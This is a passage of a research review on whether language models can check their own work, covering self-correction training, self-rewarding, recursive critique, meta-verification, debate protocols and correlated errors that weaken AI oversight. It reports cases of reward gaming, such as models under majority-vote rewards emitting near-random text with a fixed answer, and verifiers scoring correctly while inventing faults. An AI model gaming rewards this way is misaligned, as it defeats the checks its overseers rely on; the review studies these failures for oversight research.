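None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026. The closest was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which gained three points on SAT, reaching 100%, and one or two points on BBEH in Stav and colleagues' test. The collapses that Huang and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5 are therefore a poor guide to current systems, and the "cannot" in their paper's title is out of date for tasks like SAT. The smaller models in the experiments by Zhang, Kim and Samanta and their colleagues are more recent than GPT-3.5, but they were well behind the best systems of their time.

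Leading models now do much of their reviewing before they give an answer, and some developers train them to correct themselves. So when a model is explicitly asked to review its answer, it probably finds fewer errors, and the ones it finds may be harder to repair. Strong models also have more right answers that a revision could break. If a model starts at 97% accuracy, breaking 1% of its right answers cancels out repairing 32% of its wrong ones.

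## Can a model be trained to check itself?

Unlike asking a model to review its answer, training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so it could make the model a better checker permanently. But training requires a way to decide which behaviour to encourage. Researchers have used either an answer key or the model's own verdicts, with very different results.

### Learning from an answer key

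Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. When answers can be checked, the model answers a question several times, and a program compares each final answer with the key. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

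A model can learn to recheck its work without being told to. The reward depends only on the final answer, but training also adjusts the working that led to it. If working that includes "wait, let me recheck that" reaches the right answer more often, the model will write such things more often. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several teams have seen rechecking emerge this way, but that later analyses found most of it to be fake, because it hardly affected the answer. This isn't surprising, since everything that comes before a right answer gets credit for it, including a pointless recheck.

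### Training the second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that directly trains a model to revise its answers. The model answers a question, receives a message that there might be an error, and answers again. The answer key is available only during training. SCoRe is still used for comparison, for example in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026).

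Researchers first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate its own successful corrections of mathematics problems. Its revisions still made its answers worse, with accuracy falling from 55% on the first answer to 41% on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer also failed to teach the model to correct itself. Both answers improved, but the model learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged. A model can do equally well on the training problems by correcting its mistakes or by getting the answer right first and repeating it, and the second strategy seems to be easier to learn.

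SCoRe makes that strategy less rewarding. In the first stage of training, only the second answer earns a reward, and the model pays a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can therefore gain only by revising. In the second stage both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus equal to a constant times the change in correctness. If the constant is 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, keeping a wrong one earns 0 and spoiling a right one earns −2. A trivial edit gets no bonus. (Over both answers, a successful correction would then earn 3 and two right answers only 2, so the bonus could reward a model for starting with a deliberate mistake. There is little sign of this in the results.)

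The table gives percentages of all problems.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| The same with SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, programming | 53.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| The same with SCoRe | 52.4 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 64.6 |

On mathematics, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Almost all of that improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, since the model corrected only slightly more of its wrong answers. The break-even accuracy, above which revision does more harm than good, rose from about 24% to 86%. On programming, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

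Both parts of the method helped the model revise. On mathematics, the gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus. Training a model only to give one good answer did not teach it to revise well. It got 61.8% right at first, the highest first-answer score, but lost 2.4 points when it revised.

### Training only the verdicts

Chen and colleagues went further and trained models only to judge their own answers. At each step, a small Qwen2.5 model answered mathematics problems and a program marked the answers against a key. The model then saw a problem with one of its answers and earned a reward if its verdict matched the mark. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so approving everything would have earned only half the available reward. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to answer the problems,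 which is the usual method.

The first two columns of figures show average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The last three show how often the model correctly judged solutions written by a different model. All are percentages.

| Model size (parameters) | Answers, trained to answer | Answers, trained to judge | Verdicts, untrained | Verdicts, trained to answer | Verdicts, trained to judge |
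|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training a model to judge solutions made it about as good at answering as training it to answer did, but the table doesn't show how well the untrained models answered. A separate test included the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose majority vote was right on 52.2% of one set of competition problems. Training it to answer raised this to 54.2%, and training it to judge raised it to 55.2%, so both gains were small. The most likely explanation for the benefit is that judging a solution often requires working out the answer.

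The models trained to judge also wrote much less. The largest used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart, but it scored lower on the 2025 AIME, with 11.7% compared to the counterpart's 18.1%. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the smallest and largest models their best averages, 22.7% and 40.3% respectively.

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to answer doesn't improve self-verification. The table supports this for the two smaller models, at least when they judge another model's work. But the largest model tested gained 4.4 points from learning to answer, almost as much as the 5.0 it gained from learning to judge.

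### What a model's own verdicts are worth

Answer keys are limited, especially for problems that nobody has solved, so it would be very useful if a model could train on its own verdicts. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model could gain this way. Its generation-verification gap is verifier gain (the accuracy of the answers a model accepts, minus the accuracy of all its answers) calculated separately for each question and then averaged. A model therefore gets no credit merely for knowing which questions are hard.

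The gap is roughly what a model would gain if training made all its answers resemble the ones it accepts. For a 72-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the gap was between 2 and 3 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the verdict, and 3.7 when an answer had to pass three kinds of check. The smallest models mostly had no gap. Most models also had no gap on small sudoku puzzles, even though checking a sudoku only means looking for repeated numbers. The 72-billion-parameter model was an exception, and filtering raised its accuracy from 9% to 26%.

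Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers that the models themselves had accepted. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, in both large and small models. The models also became less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts, probably because they had rejected right answers that they rarely gave.

### Sharpening

A model can improve by training on its own verdicts, even though they give it no new information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this as sharpening. A model may rate some answers more highly than the ones it usually gives, and training can make it give those answers more often. For example, calculating the probability that a model assigns to a complete answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can require an enormous search. The researchers sampled 50 answers and kept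 the most probable, which often beat the standard method of taking the most likely token at each step. Training on answers chosen this way can remove the need to search each time.

Sharpening helps only if the answers a model rates highly tend to be right. Suppose a model's rating of an answer is how often it gives that answer, and each round of training triples the odds of its most common answer to each question. At first, the model gives the correct answer to 17 × 24, 408, 60% of the time. This rises to 82% after one round and 93% after two. For the capital of Australia, it initially answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra", the correct answer, 40%. "Canberra" falls to 18% after one round and 7% after two. The model's average accuracy on the two questions is still 50%, but it now gives the wrong capital so consistently that asking several times would rarely expose the mistake.

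He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that a model rewarded for its most common answer ends up always giving the answer it gave most often at the start, provided that this answer stays the most common and becomes more so with each training step. They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases it became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

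### Rewarding the majority

Experiments on larger sets of problems have often gone well at first and then failed completely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the most common one. On two of their three training sets, the model's best score on new problems was about twice its score before training and matched that of a model trained on the true answers.

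On the third and largest set, accuracy rose for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the highest possible reward, because the answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that worked through a problem correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer.

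Other rewards fail in other ways. A study by He and colleagues tested five, and with each one, accuracy rose and then fell. Rewarding a model for the probability of its whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the only model that didn't fail under long training was specialised in mathematics, and it avoided failure only when majority votes supplied the reward.

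Researchers can delay or avoid a collapse in several ways. Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model, whose answers can't drift towards a single reply. Using only the easiest third of the problems also helped. They could stop training near the peak by tracking accuracy on 1% of the problems, but this required the true answers. They saw no collapse in 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, while larger sets reliably led to one.

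These experiments went better in one respect than the example of 408 and Sydney would suggest. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong, it still improved on other problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a convincing explanation. Each training step combines adjustments from many problems, and a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while right votes push it in a common direction. After 20 steps of training on votes, the model's majority answer had become right on 13 of 66 hard problems outside the training set where it had been wrong, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

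The effect of marking errors therefore depends mostly on whether they have something in common. Wilson and colleagues reversed 30% of the true marks at random, and the average direction of training stayed the same. When they reversed a similar share by a single rule, which favoured short wrong answers over long right ones, training pointed slightly away from the truth. This also helps explain the collapse, because answering "0" to every problem repeats the same error, so nothing cancels it.

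Using true answers as the reward still worked better than using votes. On 500 competition problems, the model's majority vote was right 74.7% of the time before training. After 20 steps, it was right 77.2% of the time with votes and 84.5% with true answers.

### Facts and calculations

Mathematics suits self-training because a model can check an answer by doing a calculation. For a factual question, such as who won a match, there may be nothing to calculate. Song and colleagues tested four sizes of one model on factual questions. The largest answered 41% correctly, and the generation-verification gap was below one percentage point for every size.

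Davidson and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that models often recognise facts they can't recall. When they taught eight open models invented facts, the models could judge statements about a fact before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged recall more than recognition. Leading models of early 2026 show the same difference. Asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Recognition is easier by chance, since guessing would get half the verdicts right and hardly any of the scores, but the model's average of 84% is still far better than guessing.

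The two findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the right score for GPT 5.4 to recognise, whereas a model that trains on its own answers must first produce the right score itself. Such a model probably also finds its own mistakes harder to reject than somebody else's, as in the experiments with planted errors. Extra reasoning barely changed how often the models recalled a fact or how accurate their verdicts were overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

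Countdown, by contrast, is an arithmetic puzzle that states its target in the question. In work by He and colleagues, small models judged their own solutions, and the verdicts served as the reward. (DeepSeekMath-V2 also learns from its own verdicts, on proofs.) One 1.7-billion-parameter model went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to solving more than 80%. The rewards became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the model found wrong solutions that it would approve, but their accuracy then recovered and there was no collapse. The researchers call this an external reward, which is a little misleading because the model is still the judge. The target comes from outside, and it lets the model reject a wrong solution however confident it was when it wrote it.

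### What the training leaves behind

A model trained with SCoRe checks its answers without an answer key, but only because its attempts were graded against one during training. The results of that outside check are stored in the model's parameters. The model has learned more than a list of answers, though, since SCoRe's programming gains came on a different set of problems from the training set.

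How well such learning transfers depends on whose mistakes the model learned from. Kumar and colleagues trained one model on fixed pairs of wrong and right programs. It could then repair 60% of faulty programs written by another model, almost exactly as many as the SCoRe model. But when it revised its own programs, its score fell by 1.8 points, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2. In a similar experiment on mathematics, a model steadily improved at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but got worse at correcting its new ones. Training changes the mistakes a model makes, so what it learned from its old mistakes applies less well to its new ones.

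There is much less evidence about unfamiliar subjects. Chen and colleagues tested their models only on mathematics, and Kumar and colleagues trained and tested separately on mathematics and programming. Neither team tested how well a model trained to check its work in one subject could do so in another. Until someone does, a model's good record on mathematics is a poor reason to trust its approval of a legal argument, for example. Its acceptance rates would have to be measured again on legal arguments that someone else had marked.

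## Do checks of checks help?

A model's verdict on an answer is often wrong, so developers have tried adding a check on the verdict, which starts the regress. The regress would be harmless if each check were easier than the one below it, because the series would soon reach a judgement that somebody could make reliably. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, judging that judgement is easier still, and so on. They compare this to a manager who reviews her staff's assessments without going through the details herself.

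### People judging critiques

Wen and colleagues tested checks of checks on 32 graduates, with 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five tasks. Some participants answered a question and showed their working. Others read two such answers and wrote a critique, ending with their own answer. Second-level critics read two critiques as well as the two answers, and third-level critics also read two second-level critiques. On school mathematics, 66% of the original answers were right, and accuracy rose to 83%, 91% and 94% over the three levels of critique. The higher-level critics also felt more confident and usually took no longer.

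This comparison gives the higher levels an advantage, because a second-level critique builds on four earlier pieces of work. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested voting with about the same total effort, either among five separate answers or among three critiques of the same two answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One answer | Vote among answers | One critique | Vote among critiques | Second-level critique |
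|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49 | 56 | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| School mathematics | 66 | 82 | 83 | 87 | 91 |
| Chinese reading | 72 | 80 | 79 | 84 | 84 |
| Figure puzzles | 65 | 78 | 75 | 77 | 80 |
| Civil service exam | 70 | 84 | 84 | 85 | 86 |

Second-level critique beat a vote among answers by 2 to 9 points, but its lead over a vote among first-level critiques was only 0 to 4 points. One question is worth 1.6 points, so a 4-point lead is fewer than three questions. None of the five differences is negative, so there may be a small real benefit. Third-level critique, which the researchers tried on two tasks, beat a vote among second-level critiques by 3 and 4 points.

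The experiment also didn't quite test the hypothesis, because it scored the critics' answers to the original question, not their judgements of the critiques. Someone who reads two worked solutions and two critiques may solve the problem better because they have more help, even if they are bad at telling a sound critique from an unsound one.

The results were more encouraging when people reviewed models that outperformed them. On hard mathematics questions, people scored 44% unaided, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63%, and people who read two of the model's answers scored 69%. But further levels of critique added little. Reading the model's critiques as well raised the score to 70%, and reading its second-level critiques lowered it to 66%. In three of the four combinations of model and task, people did worse at the third level than at the second.

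### Models judging critiques

Models gained even less from the higher levels. Wen and colleagues selected questions that a model sometimes got right, but less than 70% of the time. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, scored 32% with its first answers and 35%, 35% and 36% at the three levels of critique. On questions about common misconceptions, the first critique raised its score from 26% to 40%, and the next two levels left it slightly lower.

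Another level of critique repeated the level below because the Qwen critic mostly endorsed whatever the two candidate answers agreed on. When both were right, it gave the right answer 98% of the time. When only one was right, it did so 56% of the time, hardly better than choosing between them at random. When both were wrong, it recovered the right answer in about 1% of cases. Its second-level critiques had almost the same three success rates.

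The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) reports one team's experiments on bias. Models judging other models' verdicts were about as consistent as a single judge, and modestly less influenced by the order in which the answers appeared.

### Judging one alleged error

A second level of checking can do much better if it gets a narrower question. Nie and colleagues found that repeated votes on mathematical proofs stopped improving results after about 16 votes, and they also tried dividing the work. The model first looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in smaller parts, and lists everything that might be wrong. In separate calls, the same model receives the full proof with one alleged error and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects a proof if any alleged error gets enough "serious"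 verdicts over repeated runs.

On research-level problems, the model's AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged alleged errors. Those figures cover different sets of items, and some alleged errors may be very easy to dismiss, so comparing the share of invalid proofs caught is fairer. With a cutoff that rejected at most 5% of valid proofs, voting caught 38% of the invalid proofs of university competition problems, and the divided method caught 70%. Training the model to judge alleged errors raised the divided method's share to 90%. On the research-level problems, voting caught 36%, the divided method caught 58%, and the divided method with training caught 62%. Extra computation alone can't explain the gain, since extra votes had stopped helping.

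However, the second level can only remove false alarms. Suppose the search reports a serious error in 95 of 100 invalid proofs and in 60 of 100 valid ones. It would be useless alone, because it would reject most of the valid proofs. If the second level confirms 90% of the real errors and 5% of the false ones, the system rejects about 86 invalid proofs and three valid ones. The other five invalid proofs still pass, because the search reported no error for the second level to check. Checking critiques therefore helps to catch errors mainly by letting the first level report them more readily without the system rejecting many valid proofs.

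### DeepSeekMath-V2

The best-known system to train a model for this job is the one that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built to write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical language. An answer key is little help with proofs, because a proof can reach the right conclusion by bad reasoning. The team at the Chinese company DeepSeek proceeded as follows:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs written by a model. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
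2. The team trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then score it. The reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's. A verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults.
3. To prevent this, mathematicians scored some of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. Meta-verification means checking whether a verifier's criticisms are themselves correct.
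4. The team then trained the verifier again, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating. A right score with invented faults now earned little.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ratings from that same meta-verifier. The rise is good evidence that the training worked as designed, but weaker evidence that the analyses became more truthful. New ratings by mathematicians would have been a better test.

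The team next trained a generator to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, a generator given both tasks together tended to rate its proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24, and the self-assessment had to match the verifier's score and satisfy the meta-verifier. A worthless proof that the generator rated perfect received a reward of 0. If the generator instead identified the failure and explained it properly, the reward was 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment received 1.

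For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It revised the most promising proofs in response to the criticisms for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal score, and earned 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. These marks are stronger evidence than the 0.96 because they came from outside the system, but they don't show how much meta-verification contributed, since the system also used a great deal of computation.

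A later system got similar results with less meta-verification. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's rewards for training a proof writer by reinforcement learning, but dropped the one for self-assessment. They used meta-verification only to prepare examples for a different training method. Their system scored 30 points out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one more than a gold medal required.

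### Where the recursion stops

In DeepSeek's system, the chain of checks ends with mathematicians, who scored proofs to train the verifier and scored the verifier's analyses to train the meta-verifier. The team therefore didn't need a third model to check the meta-verifier.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' labels. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether to uphold each analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the harshest analyses were upheld, the proof got their score. If none of the reported faults were upheld, it got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

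This saves experts a lot of time, but it counts a proof as correct whenever the checks find no fault. If the verifier misses the same fault in every analysis, the meta-verifier has no report of it to check, and the proof enters the training data labeled as correct. The next verifier then learns to accept that kind of proof. Shared errors therefore limit how well checking works on the training data as well as on the answers.

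Moshkov and colleagues found an error of this kind when they audited 300 proofs. Three versions of their model each judged every proof eight times. One proof got full marks in all 24 judgements although a counterexample refutes its conclusion. No judgement contained a criticism, so a meta-verifier would have had nothing to examine.

### Grading the verifiers

Judging whether a verifier's criticisms are right requires knowing what is wrong with the proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training annotate 888 model-written proofs for university and doctoral problems. The experts judged each proof valid or invalid, located the first fatal error, and listed smaller errors separately, since the first error in a proof is often harmless. Models then judged the same proofs and explained their verdicts.

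The table shows the share of valid proofs that each of the three models accepted and the share of invalid proofs that each rejected. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
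| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation was wrong or inadequate about a quarter of the time. Someone who only wants to filter out bad proofs may not mind, but an author who uses such a critique to repair a proof will waste time on the wrong step. Newer models may do better.

The model gpt-oss-120b compared the explanations with the experts' notes and agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. But when it judged the proofs without the notes, it rejected only 39% of the invalid ones. It was a good meta-verifier because it had the notes, so its success is no evidence that checking a critique is easy without them.

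Kong and colleagues also trained one verifier with a reward for correct verdicts and another with a reward for both correct verdicts and correct explanations. On 94 new proofs, the second verifier rejected 72% of the invalid proofs and the first rejected 67%, while both accepted about the same share of valid ones. The gain and the test set are both small, but the result suggests that teaching a model to give the right reasons can improve its verdicts. As in DeepSeek's experiment, the extra information came from experts.

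### Debate

Critiques of critiques add new judgements about earlier ones. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, two models instead dispute smaller and smaller parts of an answer until they reach one that a judge can settle.

Suppose Alice claims a total for 1,024 bills, and Bob says it is wrong. Alice must give separate totals for the first 512 bills and the last 512, and the judge checks that these add up to her claim. If they do and the claim is false, at least one of the two totals must be false, so Bob picks a half with a false total and Alice divides it again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single bill, and the judge looks at it. He has done ten additions instead of 1,023, and has not had to trust either of them.

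A dispute in words can work the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one model writing a large program and another reviewing it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, the first model traces through the function, and the argument narrows to which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

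The judge sometimes has to check very little of the work. In one form of debate, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a computation of about a million steps, each combining two yes-or-no values, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. Twenty bits identify the step Bob chose, and the other three give that step's two inputs and its claimed result.

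This result assumes debaters of unlimited ability. With real debaters, the method also depends on whether the honest one can find the flaw. Bob can find it in the bills because he can add up each half himself.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that this assumption often failed when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, but neither could find it. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

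Their simplest illustration uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. With a quick test, Bob can learn that the number isn't prime, but not what its factors are. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten statements is false, but to identify it he would have to find a factor, and no known method is fast enough for numbers this large. If he guesses, they will almost certainly end up at a true statement, and Alice will win.

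In this case Bob could explain to the judge why he can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano's harder cases were ordinary arguments about physics, where an honest argument can also be long and fragile. The judge hears one side say there must be a mistake somewhere and the other say there isn't, and every step he checks seems fine. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to hold despite a few.

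One remedy is to make the debaters write out every step of their arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. But a person must in principle be able to check each step, and the model must be able to produce all of them. Alice couldn't do this for her prime number, because listing every factor she had ruled out would take too long. Another drawback is that an honest debater has to write out far more than the judge will ever read.

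In the 2025 protocol, Alice still divides her claim into parts, but Bob now gives the probability that each part is true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this for the part she picked, and a human judges the last round. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was.

In the example of the ten ranges, Bob can say that each has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick an empty range, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another division into ten, his estimate will be off by about one point. Alice earns almost nothing, because she now has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates, whereas before, Bob had to find the flaw in her argument.

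To win, an honest Alice must also be able to answer every question her argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If ten statements must all be true, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion fails. A conclusion that rests on the majority of many studies is more stable. If two-thirds of the studies show that a drug works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned to change the result.

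When Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, she loses. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but requiring stability could exclude a lot of mathematics, where one false step often invalidates the whole argument. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each division, so each division can have only a few parts. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

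These are theorems about idealised debaters, and experimental results are mixed. Wen and colleagues cite two studies that found promising results on a reading test and a broader study that found limited benefits.

### Spot checks instead of a second debater

Debate also needs at least one of the two models to argue for the truth, and the models to be about equally able. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that neither is guaranteed, and show that one untrusted model can sometimes be enough. They consider tasks that depend on many small human judgements, such as whether each passage of a long contract is acceptable. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 5% of the model's answers are wrong, a person can check a random sample. When that many answers are wrong, sixty checks would find a wrong one more than 95% of the time, however long the contract is. A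 separate protocol verifies that the model combined the answers correctly. If one wrong answer could change the conclusion, there is no general shortcut of this kind, and the person may have to check every answer.

People also make mistakes when they check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for this in a review that accepts a claim only if it passes every check. It requires a known limit on how often each check can pass a false claim. A person's mistake can also make a true claim fail, even if the test itself never would. Suppose a person uses Freivalds' test on a matrix product and carries out each round correctly 98% of the time. After five rounds, a wrong product has about a 3% chance of passing and a correct one about a 90% chance. After twenty, a wrong product almost never passes, but a correct one passes only 67% of the time.

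## Is a second model an independent checker?

If a model tends to miss its own mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have a different model check its answers. This works to the extent that the two models' mistakes are independent, meaning the checker is no more likely to err on questions the generator gets wrong than on other questions.

Suppose a generator model and a checker model each get 80% of questions right. If their mistakes are independent, the checker would correctly answer 80% of the questions that the generator gets wrong, so it could catch most of the errors. If they make exactly the same mistakes, it can catch none. We can't distinguish these cases from the models' accuracy, which is the same in both.

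Two separate models can easily make the same mistakes, for instance because they were trained on much the same text. Wittgenstein's newspaper reader would do better to buy a rival paper than a second copy, unless both papers printed the same agency report. A fresh conversation with the same model is even less independent. The model no longer sees its earlier working, which may help if that working was misleading, but it keeps any misconception it learned in training.

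### The same model, its relatives and other models

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. In the main comparison, 21 of them judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as Llama 3 or Qwen3) and answers from other families. Verifier gain, which is precision minus the generator's accuracy, was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families.

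Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers. They accepted more wrong answers from themselves or models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to similar texts. The more a generator's solutions resembled the verifier's, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Greater similarity also went with smaller gains across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

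Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already recheck while solving. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such rechecking may be part of the explanation, but the phrases don't show that the models really checked their work, and earlier studies found that much of this rechecking hardly affects the answer.

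The comparison also favours verifying other families' answers when the verifier is strong. A strong model judging its own answers has few errors to find, mostly on hard questions. When it judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, so there are more errors to remove. But the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek's output, so some pairs counted as different families are related. That probably makes the advantage of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

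Gains were larger on mathematics problems, Sudoku and logical formulas than on questions about science, social science or common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as answering. Freivalds' test is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues say there is none. The test would save almost nothing on the 4-by-4 matrices they used.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

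In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

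Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. The researchers recognise that part of this agreement must come from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, but whatever the cause, a second model that shares an error will not catch it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is

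(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model splits 51–49 between two options and the other splits 49–51, the measure counts them as agreeing about half the time, whereas comparing only their top choices would count them as disagreeing completely.

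Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The researchers had no way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, so they could not test what causes the similarity or whether it causes the favouritism.

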